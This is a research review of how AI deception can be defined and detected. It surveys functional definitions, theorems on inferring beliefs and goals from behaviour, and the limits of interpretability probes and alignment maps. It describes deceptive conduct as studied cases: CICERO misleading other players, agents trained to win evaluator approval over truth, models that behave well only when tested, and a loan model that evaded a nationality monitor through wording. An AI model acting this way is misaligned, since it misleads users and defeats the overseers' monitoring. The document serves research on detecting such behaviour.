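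The argument therefore shows only that a deception feature might not exist, and experiments are needed to find out whether one does. A detector that works in only some cases would still be useful, but if it found no deception, we could not take that as evidence that the network was honest. Some sceptics also doubt that interpretability tools will be good enough before AI systems can carry out a deceptive plan.

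### Whether goals can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise similar doubts about goals. They conclude that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is from its behaviour or its internals.

Some of their objections to behavioural measures are about unusual cases. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that is looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both mice a score of zero. This seems reasonable when the test provides no information, and the tester can add cheese to make it informative.

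Deciding how precisely to describe a goal is more difficult. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. Similarly, if a language model blocks administrators from reaching its weights, its goal might be to prevent only that, or to prevent any outside interference. More tests can rule out some of these descriptions, but there is always a more detailed one that nobody has tested.

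Other agents add another complication. Suppose two mice can both smell the cheese, and one moves away from it. The second mouse has to decide whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects the second to do. Researchers can solve small games like this, such as the war game, but the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

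Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system doesn't solve these problems. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, and a single system may use several. A goal may also depend partly on the environment. For example, a mouse could find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They cite a study by El-Gaby and others in which mice's brains tracked progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly.

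They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the networks do not encode their goals directly. This evidence is weak, because a network's weights completely determine what it does, and running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed its task. The experiment shows that these classifiers could not extract the task from raw weights, whereas most interpretability research examines the activations of one network while it runs.

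Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to put AI agents in realistic simulations with other agents and observe what they do, such as whether they persist or respect social norms, without deciding what their goals are. They acknowledge that people's uses of AI will change, so a simulation may soon stop resembling real use. They also accept that existing measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

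### Definitions that leave out the deceiver's mind

Biologists had to define deception for animals that probably can't form complex intentions. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) describes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's solution, which counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically conveys misinformation and benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a definition of this kind, called a *functional* definition, because the usefulness of attributing intentions to language models is still unclear.

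In their 2023 survey *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. By this definition, the system doesn't need a goal in any deeper sense, as long as the false beliefs are systematically related to some outcome that its training or operation promotes.

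One of Park and colleagues' examples is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues found this in the game's records, without looking inside CICERO. They argue that it makes little difference whether such a system is only playing a role, since a deceptive role can do as much harm.

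Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, put a functional definition into mathematical form. In a game where both players are already doing the best they can against each other, S has an incentive to deceive T about a hidden variable if

- T would have decided differently if S had used some policy that was worse for S, and T had responded as well as possible;
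- S would have no such influence if T could see the hidden variable; and
- T's decisions differ from those it would make if it could see the variable and S kept its policy.

The war game's signaller meets all these conditions. It always defends, so the target never attacks. If the signaller honestly retreated when weak, the target would attack it. If the target could see the signaller's type, it would attack whenever the signaller was weak, whatever the signaller did. The conditions therefore give the expected answer without referring to the signaller's beliefs. Under the behavioural test for belief, by contrast, the signaller had no belief about its own type.

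Ward, Toni and Belardinelli also prove that if S affects T's utility only by influencing T's decisions, T does best when S is truthful.

Their definition also covers cases that many people would not call deception. Suppose an AI in a nuclear command system wants to prevent a launch and can withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. If an enemy attack is unlikely, the human commander will not launch without seeing the report, so the AI withholds it. The AI then has an incentive to deceive the commander about something it doesn't know itself. In another example, an AI earns its reward by giving a diamond's location in coordinates too precise for people to understand, which leaves the owner guessing whether the diamond is still in the vault. This also counts as deception under the definition, even though the AI gains nothing from the owner's confusion.

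Ward, Toni and Belardinelli call this generality both a strength and a weakness. Passing such a broad test provides more assurance about a system, but a narrower definition would describe an agent's behaviour more precisely. They also point out that an agent could get around definitions based on honesty by manipulating its own beliefs and then sincerely reporting something false.

### An honest mistake and a misleading truth

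Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to increase sales. The shop's database wrongly lists a laptop's battery life as 20 hours instead of 8, so the chatbot tells customers 20 hours, and many of them buy the laptop as a result. If the database had been correct, the chatbot would have told them 8 hours.

This is not deception under the definition that Sahbane and colleagues use, which requires that the deceiver not believe the false claim. The chatbot believes it, since it acts as though the battery lasts 20 hours and would have acted differently if it had observed otherwise.

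Park and colleagues' definition takes more investigation to apply. The chatbot gives every customer the same false belief, and its training promotes sales, not accuracy. But the false belief is a means of selling laptops only if the prospect of sales helps explain why the chatbot makes the battery claim. *AI Deception*, the 2025 survey, suggests three signs that an error has become a strategy. The system makes the claim more often when the reward is greater, repeats it in similar situations, and benefits from its effect on what people believe and do. The battery claim shows the last two signs but not the first, since the chatbot would repeat whatever figure was in the database.

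Now suppose training had taught the chatbot to repeat errors that help sales and correct errors that hurt them. All three signs would then be present, even if the chatbot believed everything it said. In that case, its behavior would not be deception under the belief-based definition, though the shop's customers would probably consider it deceptive.

Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for a model that trades stocks. A model that has traded on insider information can protect its gains by denying it, while one that hasn't traded on it would gain nothing by falsely confessing. If the model favours the false denial but not the false confession, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading people influences its answers.

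In the second case, a customer asks whether the laptop has had any battery problems. The chatbot replies that nobody has complained this month. This is true, but the manufacturer recalled the laptop last month because of battery fires. The chatbot has the recall notice and chooses this answer because the customer would not buy the laptop otherwise.

The belief-based definition counts this as deception because the relevant false proposition is the customer's conclusion that there have been no problems. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* confirms that the definition covers true statements and strategic omissions.

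Park and colleagues' definition also counts such answers as deception if the chatbot gives them regularly. It is less clear whether a single misleading answer counts, because the definition requires a systematic pattern. This could be a serious limitation if an AI system behaved honestly for years and deceived people only once, when the stakes were highest.

The 2025 survey's formal definition gives the expected answer in both cases, but only because it refers to the signaller's belief. It requires the receiver's belief to differ from the signaller's, but not to be false. In the battery case, the customer and the chatbot believe the same thing, so the definition doesn't count this as deception. To apply this condition to a real chatbot, we would have to find out what it believes, although the survey presents the definition as one that doesn't depend on the system's mental states.

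Park and colleagues' definition avoids the deceiver's beliefs but still refers to the listener's, which are usually easier to establish because researchers can ask customers what they think or observe what they buy. This advantage disappears if the listener is another neural network, such as a monitor that checks the chatbot's messages. The definition by Ward, Toni and Belardinelli avoids the listener's beliefs too, and refers instead to what the listener would do if it could see the truth. Applying it requires predicting the listener's behaviour in a situation that may never have occurred.

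### Habit and strategy

A functional definition can treat very different kinds of deceiver alike. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares a stick insect, a dog and a poker player. The insect's body fools predators whatever the insect does. The dog whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, and may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. If the dog keeps whining in the same way after its owner becomes sceptical, that suggests habit, whereas a good poker player would change tactics.

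For many harms, this difference may not matter. Developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters its users and train it to do so less, without knowing whether it means to mislead them. But a system that plans around what its overseers believe might learn to behave well only when it is being measured. Shkolnikov therefore considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model chose a misleading answer.

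Many of the sceptics also want to keep some mental terms, because they think strategic deception can't be defined without them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* agrees that strategic deception is hard even to discuss without such terms, but considers avoiding them a possibly promising approach in practice. For example, researchers could vary how obvious it is to a model that it is being tested, and measure how much its behaviour changes. A large change would not establish deception, but it would give developers reason not to rely on the model's good behaviour in tests.

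## Whether behaviour settles what a system believes and wants

Several theorems show that a tester can work out an agent's model of the world from its choices alone. Others show that two agents with different goals can behave identically throughout training. These results don't conflict, because they make different assumptions about how many situations the tester can observe and whether the tester already knows what the agent wants.

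### Recovering a causal model from choices

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent whose utility function the tester knows. The tester can make *local interventions*, which change one variable regardless of the others, for example by fixing its value or flipping yes to no. The tester can also mix interventions, making each with some probability. The agent knows the mixture and always responds with an optimal policy. From these policies alone, the tester can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's utility.

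The proof looks for the mixtures at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose an agent bets on whether a machine has a fault, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. It bets that there is no fault, so the tester learns only that the probability of a fault, p, is at most one half. The tester then announces that someone will break the machine with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The probability of a fault is now q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent changes its bet when this passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then

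$$0.375+0.625\,p=0.5,\qquad\text{so } p=0.2$$

To find out whether power surges cause faults, the tester forces a surge and repeats the procedure, then prevents surges and repeats it again. If the two answers differ, surges influence faults. If surges and faults occurred together only because old wiring caused both, the two answers would be the same.

Real agents often fall short of the best possible expected utility. If the shortfall is always at most some small amount δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the tester may miss weak causal links. Also, in rare environments, a variable affects only the spread of the utility and not its average, so the agent has no reason to respond to it.

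The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the agent's utility by changing something else in the environment, and this restriction matters more for deception. A weather forecaster's decision qualifies, but the signaller's move in the war game does not, because the signaller gets most of its utility by influencing the target. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to decisions like the signaller's, and Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan.

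### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. The tester gives the agent goals with up to n steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For each goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy then determines the probability P of each transition between states with an error of at most

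$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and about 0.02 if it can handle 1,001.

The tester learns the probabilities by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a robot can attempt a jump as often as it likes. Its goal is to either press the left button and then succeed in at most k of its next 100 jumps, or press the right button and then succeed in more than k of them. If k is small, a capable robot presses the right button. The tester raises k until the robot switches to the left. If it switches at around k = 30, a jump succeeds about 30% of the time.

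The method doesn't work for an agent that is competent only at goals about the very next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's policy, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. But the method can work despite some incompetence. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption.

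*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that can't see the whole state of the environment. The goals must still refer to the real state, because an agent can be optimal for goals about its own observations without knowing what state produced them. This could matter for AI systems that learn from human feedback, because people can reward only what they can observe.

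Both theorems show how to recover the way the environment really works, which is not quite the same as what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy contains this information, but they don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. They can recover something like the agent's subjective model by assuming instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own beliefs, but the tester still has to know the agent's goal. An older method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers the goal from the policy and a model of the environment. A tester who knows neither the goal nor the agent's model can't use either method directly.

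### What preferences reveal about causal beliefs

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) assume that the tester doesn't know what a decision maker believes or wants, but does know how it ranks every possible intervention, including conditional ones such as "if inflation is high, raise the interest rate". They prove that the ranking satisfies five axioms exactly when it fits some causal model, together with probabilities for the settings and utilities for the outcomes. One axiom requires that setting variables to the values they already have makes no difference. Another rules out circular causation.

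The method infers causal beliefs from indifference. Suppose a central bank is indifferent between raising the interest rate to 5% and raising it to 5% while also holding unemployment at 6%. The bank may believe unemployment would be 6% at that interest rate anyway, or it may expect 7% and not care about the difference. Halpern and Piermont prove that the ranking identifies a single causal model only if no more than one value would ever leave the decision maker indifferent in this way.

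An agent's behaviour may therefore not reveal its beliefs about things it doesn't care about. If a chatbot cared only about sales, its choices might reveal what it believed would make customers buy, but not what it believed would happen to them afterwards.

Such a ranking would also be hard to obtain from an AI system, because a policy shows only which action the agent prefers most, not how it ranks the others. Richens and colleagues make this point about an older theorem of this type.

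### Predicting an agent in a new environment

Testers usually see an agent in only a few environments and want to know what it will do in another. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much testers can conclude. They assume that the agent maximizes expected utility according to its own causal model, that testers can measure this utility, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts what each of its decisions would cause in the environment where testers observed it.

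In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Two of the five equally common types of patient have good blood pressure. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make the same predictions about everything the AI has seen but different predictions about the new patients.

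| Probability of recovery | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0. Observers of the original patients can't tell which model the AI has.

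The general result says when observers can rule out a decision. Let Y be 1 if the outcome is good and 0 otherwise, and suppose an intervention fixes the variable Z at the value z. If the agent has no other information about the case, observers can be sure that it will not choose d* exactly when there is another decision d for which

$$P_d(Y{=}1,Z{=}z)-P_{d^*}(Y{=}1,Z{=}z)-P_{d^*}(Z\neq z)>0$$

The first two terms compare the decisions in cases where Z already had the value z. The last term is the share of cases where it didn't. The original data don't show what would happen in those cases after the intervention, so the formula assumes the worst for d and the best for d*.

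In the medical example, 40% of the original patients already had good blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which gives treatment 1 an advantage of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The other 60% could change this by up to 0.6 in either direction. The AI might therefore believe that treatment 1's advantage for the new patients is anything from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can't rule out either treatment. If only 10% of the original patients had lacked good blood pressure, observers could have ruled out treatment 0 with the same advantage of 0.2.

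The result depends on its assumptions. If the AI has learned its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the doctors' measure is good, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two measures, the range runs from −1 to 1 and the observations are useless. They are also useless if the AI learns that the blood pressure mechanism has changed but observers have no information about how it changed. Observing the AI in more environments helps, because each one can rule out more of the models the AI might have.

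Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues count an AI as intending to be fair if, according to its own model, a person's expected outcome would be the same had they belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with this intention, so observers could never establish from behaviour alone that the AI meant to be unfair.

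### Goals that look the same in training

Friedl and colleagues study what happens when developers don't know which goal an agent has learned. They want an AI to answer questions honestly about *latent variables*, which the people asking cannot observe directly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge".

Developers usually can't see an agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly, but they can reward answers they know to be true. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about when honest and truthful answers coincide makes this approach look promising. Richens and Everitt showed that a sufficiently capable agent has an almost correct model of its environment. If the agent's observations are enough to determine the answer to a question, a capable enough agent will assign the true answer a probability above one half. Its best guess is then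 true, so rewarding true answers also rewards honest ones.

An agent's behaviour in training may not show what it will do elsewhere. A training environment is *ambiguous* between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. If the goals call for very different behaviour outside training, the agent can learn to competently pursue the wrong one. This may have happened to the first CoinRun agent, since getting the coin and reaching the end of the level required the same moves throughout its training.

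Friedl and colleagues apply this to an agent that judges whether code is correct. A human engineer evaluates its answers. The agent could report what it believes about the code, or it could be an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what it expects the engineer to believe.

Suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 training examples correctly. After training, the agents judge 1,000 harder examples, 300 of which contain subtle flaws that the engineer misses. Assume both agents can find every flaw and predict every mistake the engineer makes.

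| Share of answers that are | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| True, in training | 100% | 100% |
| Approved by the engineer, in training | 100% | 100% |
| True, on the harder code | 100% | 70% |
| Approved by the engineer, on the harder code | 70% | 100% |

The training scores can't distinguish the agents. If the engineer went on scoring them on the harder code, the evaluation simulator would look better.

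Friedl and colleagues' main impossibility theorem covers this situation. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour one agent over another when both are robustly optimal on the training situations, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem holds even under the assumption that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables.

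Adding the harder code to the training set can favour dishonest agents. Another of their theorems covers *learnable mistakes*, where the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes such mistakes in training, every robustly optimal agent is dishonest, because agents are rewarded for giving the evaluator's answer. For example, if 50 of the 1,000 training examples contain a type of flaw that the engineer always overlooks, the honest agent scores 95% and the evaluation simulator scores 100%.

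Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer mislabelled 5% of the examples at random, nobody could predict which ones. The true answer would still be the best guess about the engineer's label, so answering honestly would still get the highest expected score, 95%.

The proof about learnable mistakes uses Richens and Everitt's theorem to show that the agent doesn't believe the answer it gives. The theorem's restrictions therefore apply to the proof too, including the one on decisions that affect utility through the environment. A less capable agent might repeat the engineer's mistakes because it had also missed the flaws, and its answers would then be honest.

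### How the results fit together

| | What the tester observes | The agent's goal | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | Best policies under all mixtures of local interventions | Known | The causal model of everything that influences utility |
| Richens and colleagues | Good policies for many goals in one environment | Known | How the environment changes from state to state |
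| Halpern and Piermont | A ranking of all interventions | Unknown | The agent's causal model and utilities, except where indifference hides them |
| Bellot and colleagues | Decisions and outcomes in one or a few environments | Known, or related to a known one | Sometimes, which decisions the agent will avoid elsewhere |
| Friedl and colleagues | Answers in the training situations | Unknown | Not whether the agent is honest |

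The honest agent and the evaluation simulator could have the same causal model. Both know that the code is flawed and that the engineer will miss it, and they differ only in what they want. The developers therefore couldn't work out which agent they had by recovering its beliefs. They could distinguish the two with a wide enough range of interventions, because the agents give different answers when the engineer's judgment differs from the truth.

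Testers could try to create such a case by having a colleague hide a subtle flaw in some code, record it, and ask the agent whether the code is correct. An honest agent would report the flaw, and an evaluation simulator that expected the usual engineer to judge its answer would not. But if the evaluation simulator guessed that its evaluator knew about the flaw, it would report the flaw too. To interpret the answer, the testers would need to know one of the agent's beliefs, namely who it thought was judging it.

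Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent's policy changes. It has similar problems when applied to a deployed model. Suppose the testers want to know whether the code-checking agent gives its answers to win approval, so they tell it that the engineer will approve any answer. Like the recommender in the earlier example, an agent that wanted only approval would have no reason to change its policy. If it carried on as before out of habit, the test would wrongly suggest that it had not been seeking approval. The agent might also not believe the testers.

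A change in behaviour is still useful evidence about the situations in which the testers observed it. How far that evidence applies to a new situation depends on how much it resembles the old ones, as Bellot and colleagues' formula shows for a simple case. Testers can easily vary a language model's circumstances by rewriting its prompt, so they can cover many more situations than the doctors could. But the situations that matter most for deception are often those in which people can't check the answer, and these are the hardest to include in a test.

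### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but they do not address how likely this is. A training method counts as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If developers had good evidence that their method tends to find honest policies first, perhaps because these are simpler to learn, the theorem would no longer apply. Developers can't get this evidence from training scores, because both agents score the same.

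Friedl and colleagues also apply their results to systems without goals, including Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI. The corresponding failure in Scientist AI would be a Predictor that treats "X is true" as meaning "informed people say X".

Developers could also look inside the network and prefer agents whose answers match what they appear to believe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback during training. But a truth probe used to read those beliefs can have the same ambiguity. If the engineer labels all of the probe's training examples correctly, "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct" always get the same label, so the probe could learn to read either one.

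## Whether a belief found inside a network is really there

An interpretability tool can create the structure it appears to find, whereas a truth probe trained on the engineer's labels might read the wrong variable but would still read something in the network. Sutter and colleagues prove this for alignment maps, which translate a network's activations into the variables of a simple causal model. If a map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match a network to any algorithm that gives the same answers as the network.

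### How a map can invent a variable

The theorem needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activations would make the remaining layers give that answer.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
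- The network does the task correctly.

Most of these conditions are fairly mild for a large network. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost always holds for language models with random weights. They also gave 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The proofs treat activations as exact numbers, whereas computers round them.

The proof of the theorem constructs a map that first re-expresses the activations so that each new coordinate identifies the input by itself. The map can then use any coordinate to look up the value that any variable in the algorithm has for that input, so any coordinate can stand for any variable.

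The second step deals with swaps, in which researchers copy one variable's coordinates from a source input into a base input. A swap produces a mixture of two serial numbers that never occurs when the network runs normally. The map must turn this mixture back into activations, and these can be any activations. It can therefore be built to send each mixture to unused activations that make the network give the same answer as the algorithm would after the swap. There are always enough unused activations, because the mixtures are countable and the suitable activations are uncountable.

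In the equality task, for example, copying "first pair matches" from the source D, D, E, F into the base A, B, C, C makes the algorithm answer True. The map detects this mixture and sends it to activations that produce True. The network passes the test even if it never compares the two objects in a pair, because the map has done the comparison.

This is a serious problem for definitions that refer to beliefs. Suppose a network answers yes-or-no questions truthfully and represents nothing about its overseers. We can write an algorithm that works out what the overseers believe, checks whether they are mistaken, and reverses their answer if they are. It gives the same true answers as the network, so some map makes the network appear to follow these steps. Anyone who trusted that map would conclude that the network keeps track of its overseers' false beliefs, as a deceiver would. Another map,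 also with a perfect score, would show the network honestly reporting its own belief.

The theorem applies only to algorithms that give the same answers as the network, so it doesn't imply that a map could find an honest algorithm in a network that answers falsely. But a check for deception is most useful when two systems give the same answers for different reasons, and an unrestricted map can't tell such systems apart.

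### Matching networks that cannot do the task

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. To see whether they could find one in practice, Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks as maps. They began with the equality task and a small network like the one in the original experiments. When the maps were linear, the score fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show that the network kept its comparisons in the earlier layers. Non-linear maps scored close to 100% in every layer, so the scores no longer supported that conclusion.

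The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Guessing would score about 50%, so most of the possible improvement over guessing required no training of the network.

One algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, was harder to match. Its score stayed near 50% with every type of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples, scoring over 99% on them, but it could not fit the full set of 1.28 million. Practical maps are therefore weaker than the theorem allows, though this may not show on a small set of examples.

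A second task used language. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest models learned the task.

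Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialized models of all four sizes, even though these models had learned nothing. The match was less accurate for the fully trained versions of the two smaller models. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training squeezes these models' activations into a few directions, which makes it harder for a map to tell inputs apart.

Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest model, their score rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even with a linear map, part of the score may come from the map rather than the model.

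The main tests used new sentences with names the maps had seen in training. In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another.

| Largest Pythia model | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, familiar names | Well short of perfect | Near-perfect |
| Trained, familiar names | Close to perfect | Near-perfect |
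| Random weights, new names | No match | No match |
| Trained, new names | Fairly high | Perfect |

The map for the random model had apparently memorized facts about particular names. The trained model's map also worked for names that weren't used to train the map, which is much better evidence that the variable was in the model.

### What stricter tests cost

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. One reason, given by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, is that if a simple linear operation can extract some information, later layers of the network probably can too. They also knew of no large pretrained language model that had been found to store a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found non-linear storage in small networks that repeat sequences of symbols, where the size of a pattern records a symbol's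 position. If a large model stored a belief non-linearly, a linear search could miss it, and we might wrongly conclude that the model did not have that belief.

We could instead allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends simple probes where possible and describes a measure that Voita and Titov proposed in 2020. The measure is the amount of information needed to reconstruct the labels from the activations, including a description of the probe. A probe that merely memorizes its examples scores badly because its description is long.

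The Pythia results offer some support for this idea. A map with eight layers fitted the largest model at every stage of training, but maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later. The difficulty is deciding how much complexity to accept for more accuracy. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers argued about this for years when studying probes and never settled it.

Testing on unseen inputs seems more promising, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on them. Levinstein and Herrmann used such tests in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) to show that some truth probes failed on negations.

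Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a good explanation lets us make predictions of this kind. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child does this by comparing the two relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. They cite similar work on language models, in which variables located with linear maps helped researchers predict how a model would handle a changed task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

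Choosing the unseen inputs is difficult. New names are easy to supply, and we know the right answers. For deception, we would want to know whether a reading still works when the model has a strong reason to mislead us, perhaps about something we can't check, and success with new names would be weak evidence that it does.

We can also run the same method on a network with random weights and see whether it "finds" the belief there too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops this into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs. The comparison takes little compute for a small probe, and would have immediately exposed the problem with the perfect Pythia matches. But the paper calls it "a low bar", since a method can do better on the trained network than on the random one by reading the wrong variable.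 For example, a probe that reads "the engineer would call this correct" instead of the network's belief would pass easily.

Probes need a further test because they don't change the network. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle both text and images. In Chameleon-7B, a probe could read spatial information, and changing the activations along a single direction had the expected effect. A probe could also read this information in BAGEL, but changing one or several directions did not selectively affect the model's spatial processing. The information was present but mixed up with the model's general abilities. Interventions are therefore necessary to show that a network uses what a probe reads, though the random Pythia models show that successful interventions are not sufficient.

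### An older argument about computation

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an earlier version of this problem. They argued that almost any object carries out almost any computation if we may match physical states to computational states however we like. David Chalmers replied that, to carry out a computation, an object must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of Putnam and Searle's argument, because alignment maps already require the causal relations to match.

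They accept the conclusion in a limited sense. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm even when the map is contrived, because the map still lets someone control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. But they deny that this always explains the network's behaviour, especially on new inputs. Implementation might be enough for engineers who only want to steer a network on familiar inputs, but a safety check also has to establish what the network will do on other inputs.

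Geiger, Harding and Icard also compare the theorem with Richens and Everitt's result that a sufficiently adaptive agent must have learned a causal model of its environment. That result shows that the information is in the agent, but doesn't restrict how complex the map that extracts it can be. So even if a map extracts a causal model from such an agent, it may not be the model the agent uses.

### Several explanations for one network

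Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs was true.

The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these parts as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". This gave 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 for each part. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

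A network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true can be explained in more than one way. It might check that at least one is true and that they are not both true. Or it might check whether A is true without B, or B without A. Only the first explanation includes a step that computes whether both are true. If a safety definition required us to know whether the network represents "both are true", the answer could depend on which explanation we chose.

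Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation did not single one out, because many were about equally simple.

Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models learn many more tasks, so they might have fewer possible explanations. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively to check this. But Méloux and colleagues still found many explanations in a larger network for recognizing handwritten digits, where 3,209 parts of the last layers could perform the task.

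Even if we know which algorithm a network uses, we may not know where in the network it is carried out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment map between a network and a given simpler model is not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that perfect agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. This uncertainty would matter to engineers who wanted to monitor or remove a belief.

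If a definition of deception depends on whether a network has a particular belief, it doesn't help to accept every explanation that predicts the network's behaviour, because only some of them may contain that belief. Some people think all such explanations are acceptable, which is reasonable when they agree about everything we want to know. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities and make the same predictions.

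### Finding examples of deception to test on

A more practical approach is to test a deception detector on cases where we already know whether the model is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we don't yet have such cases, because to label an example as strategic deception, someone has to know what the model believed and wanted, which is what the detector was supposed to find out.

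Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. A second copy of the model read each summary and made the decision. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalize. It might have planned this to hide its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow setting, but someone would have to investigate which explanation is correct before using the case to test a detector.

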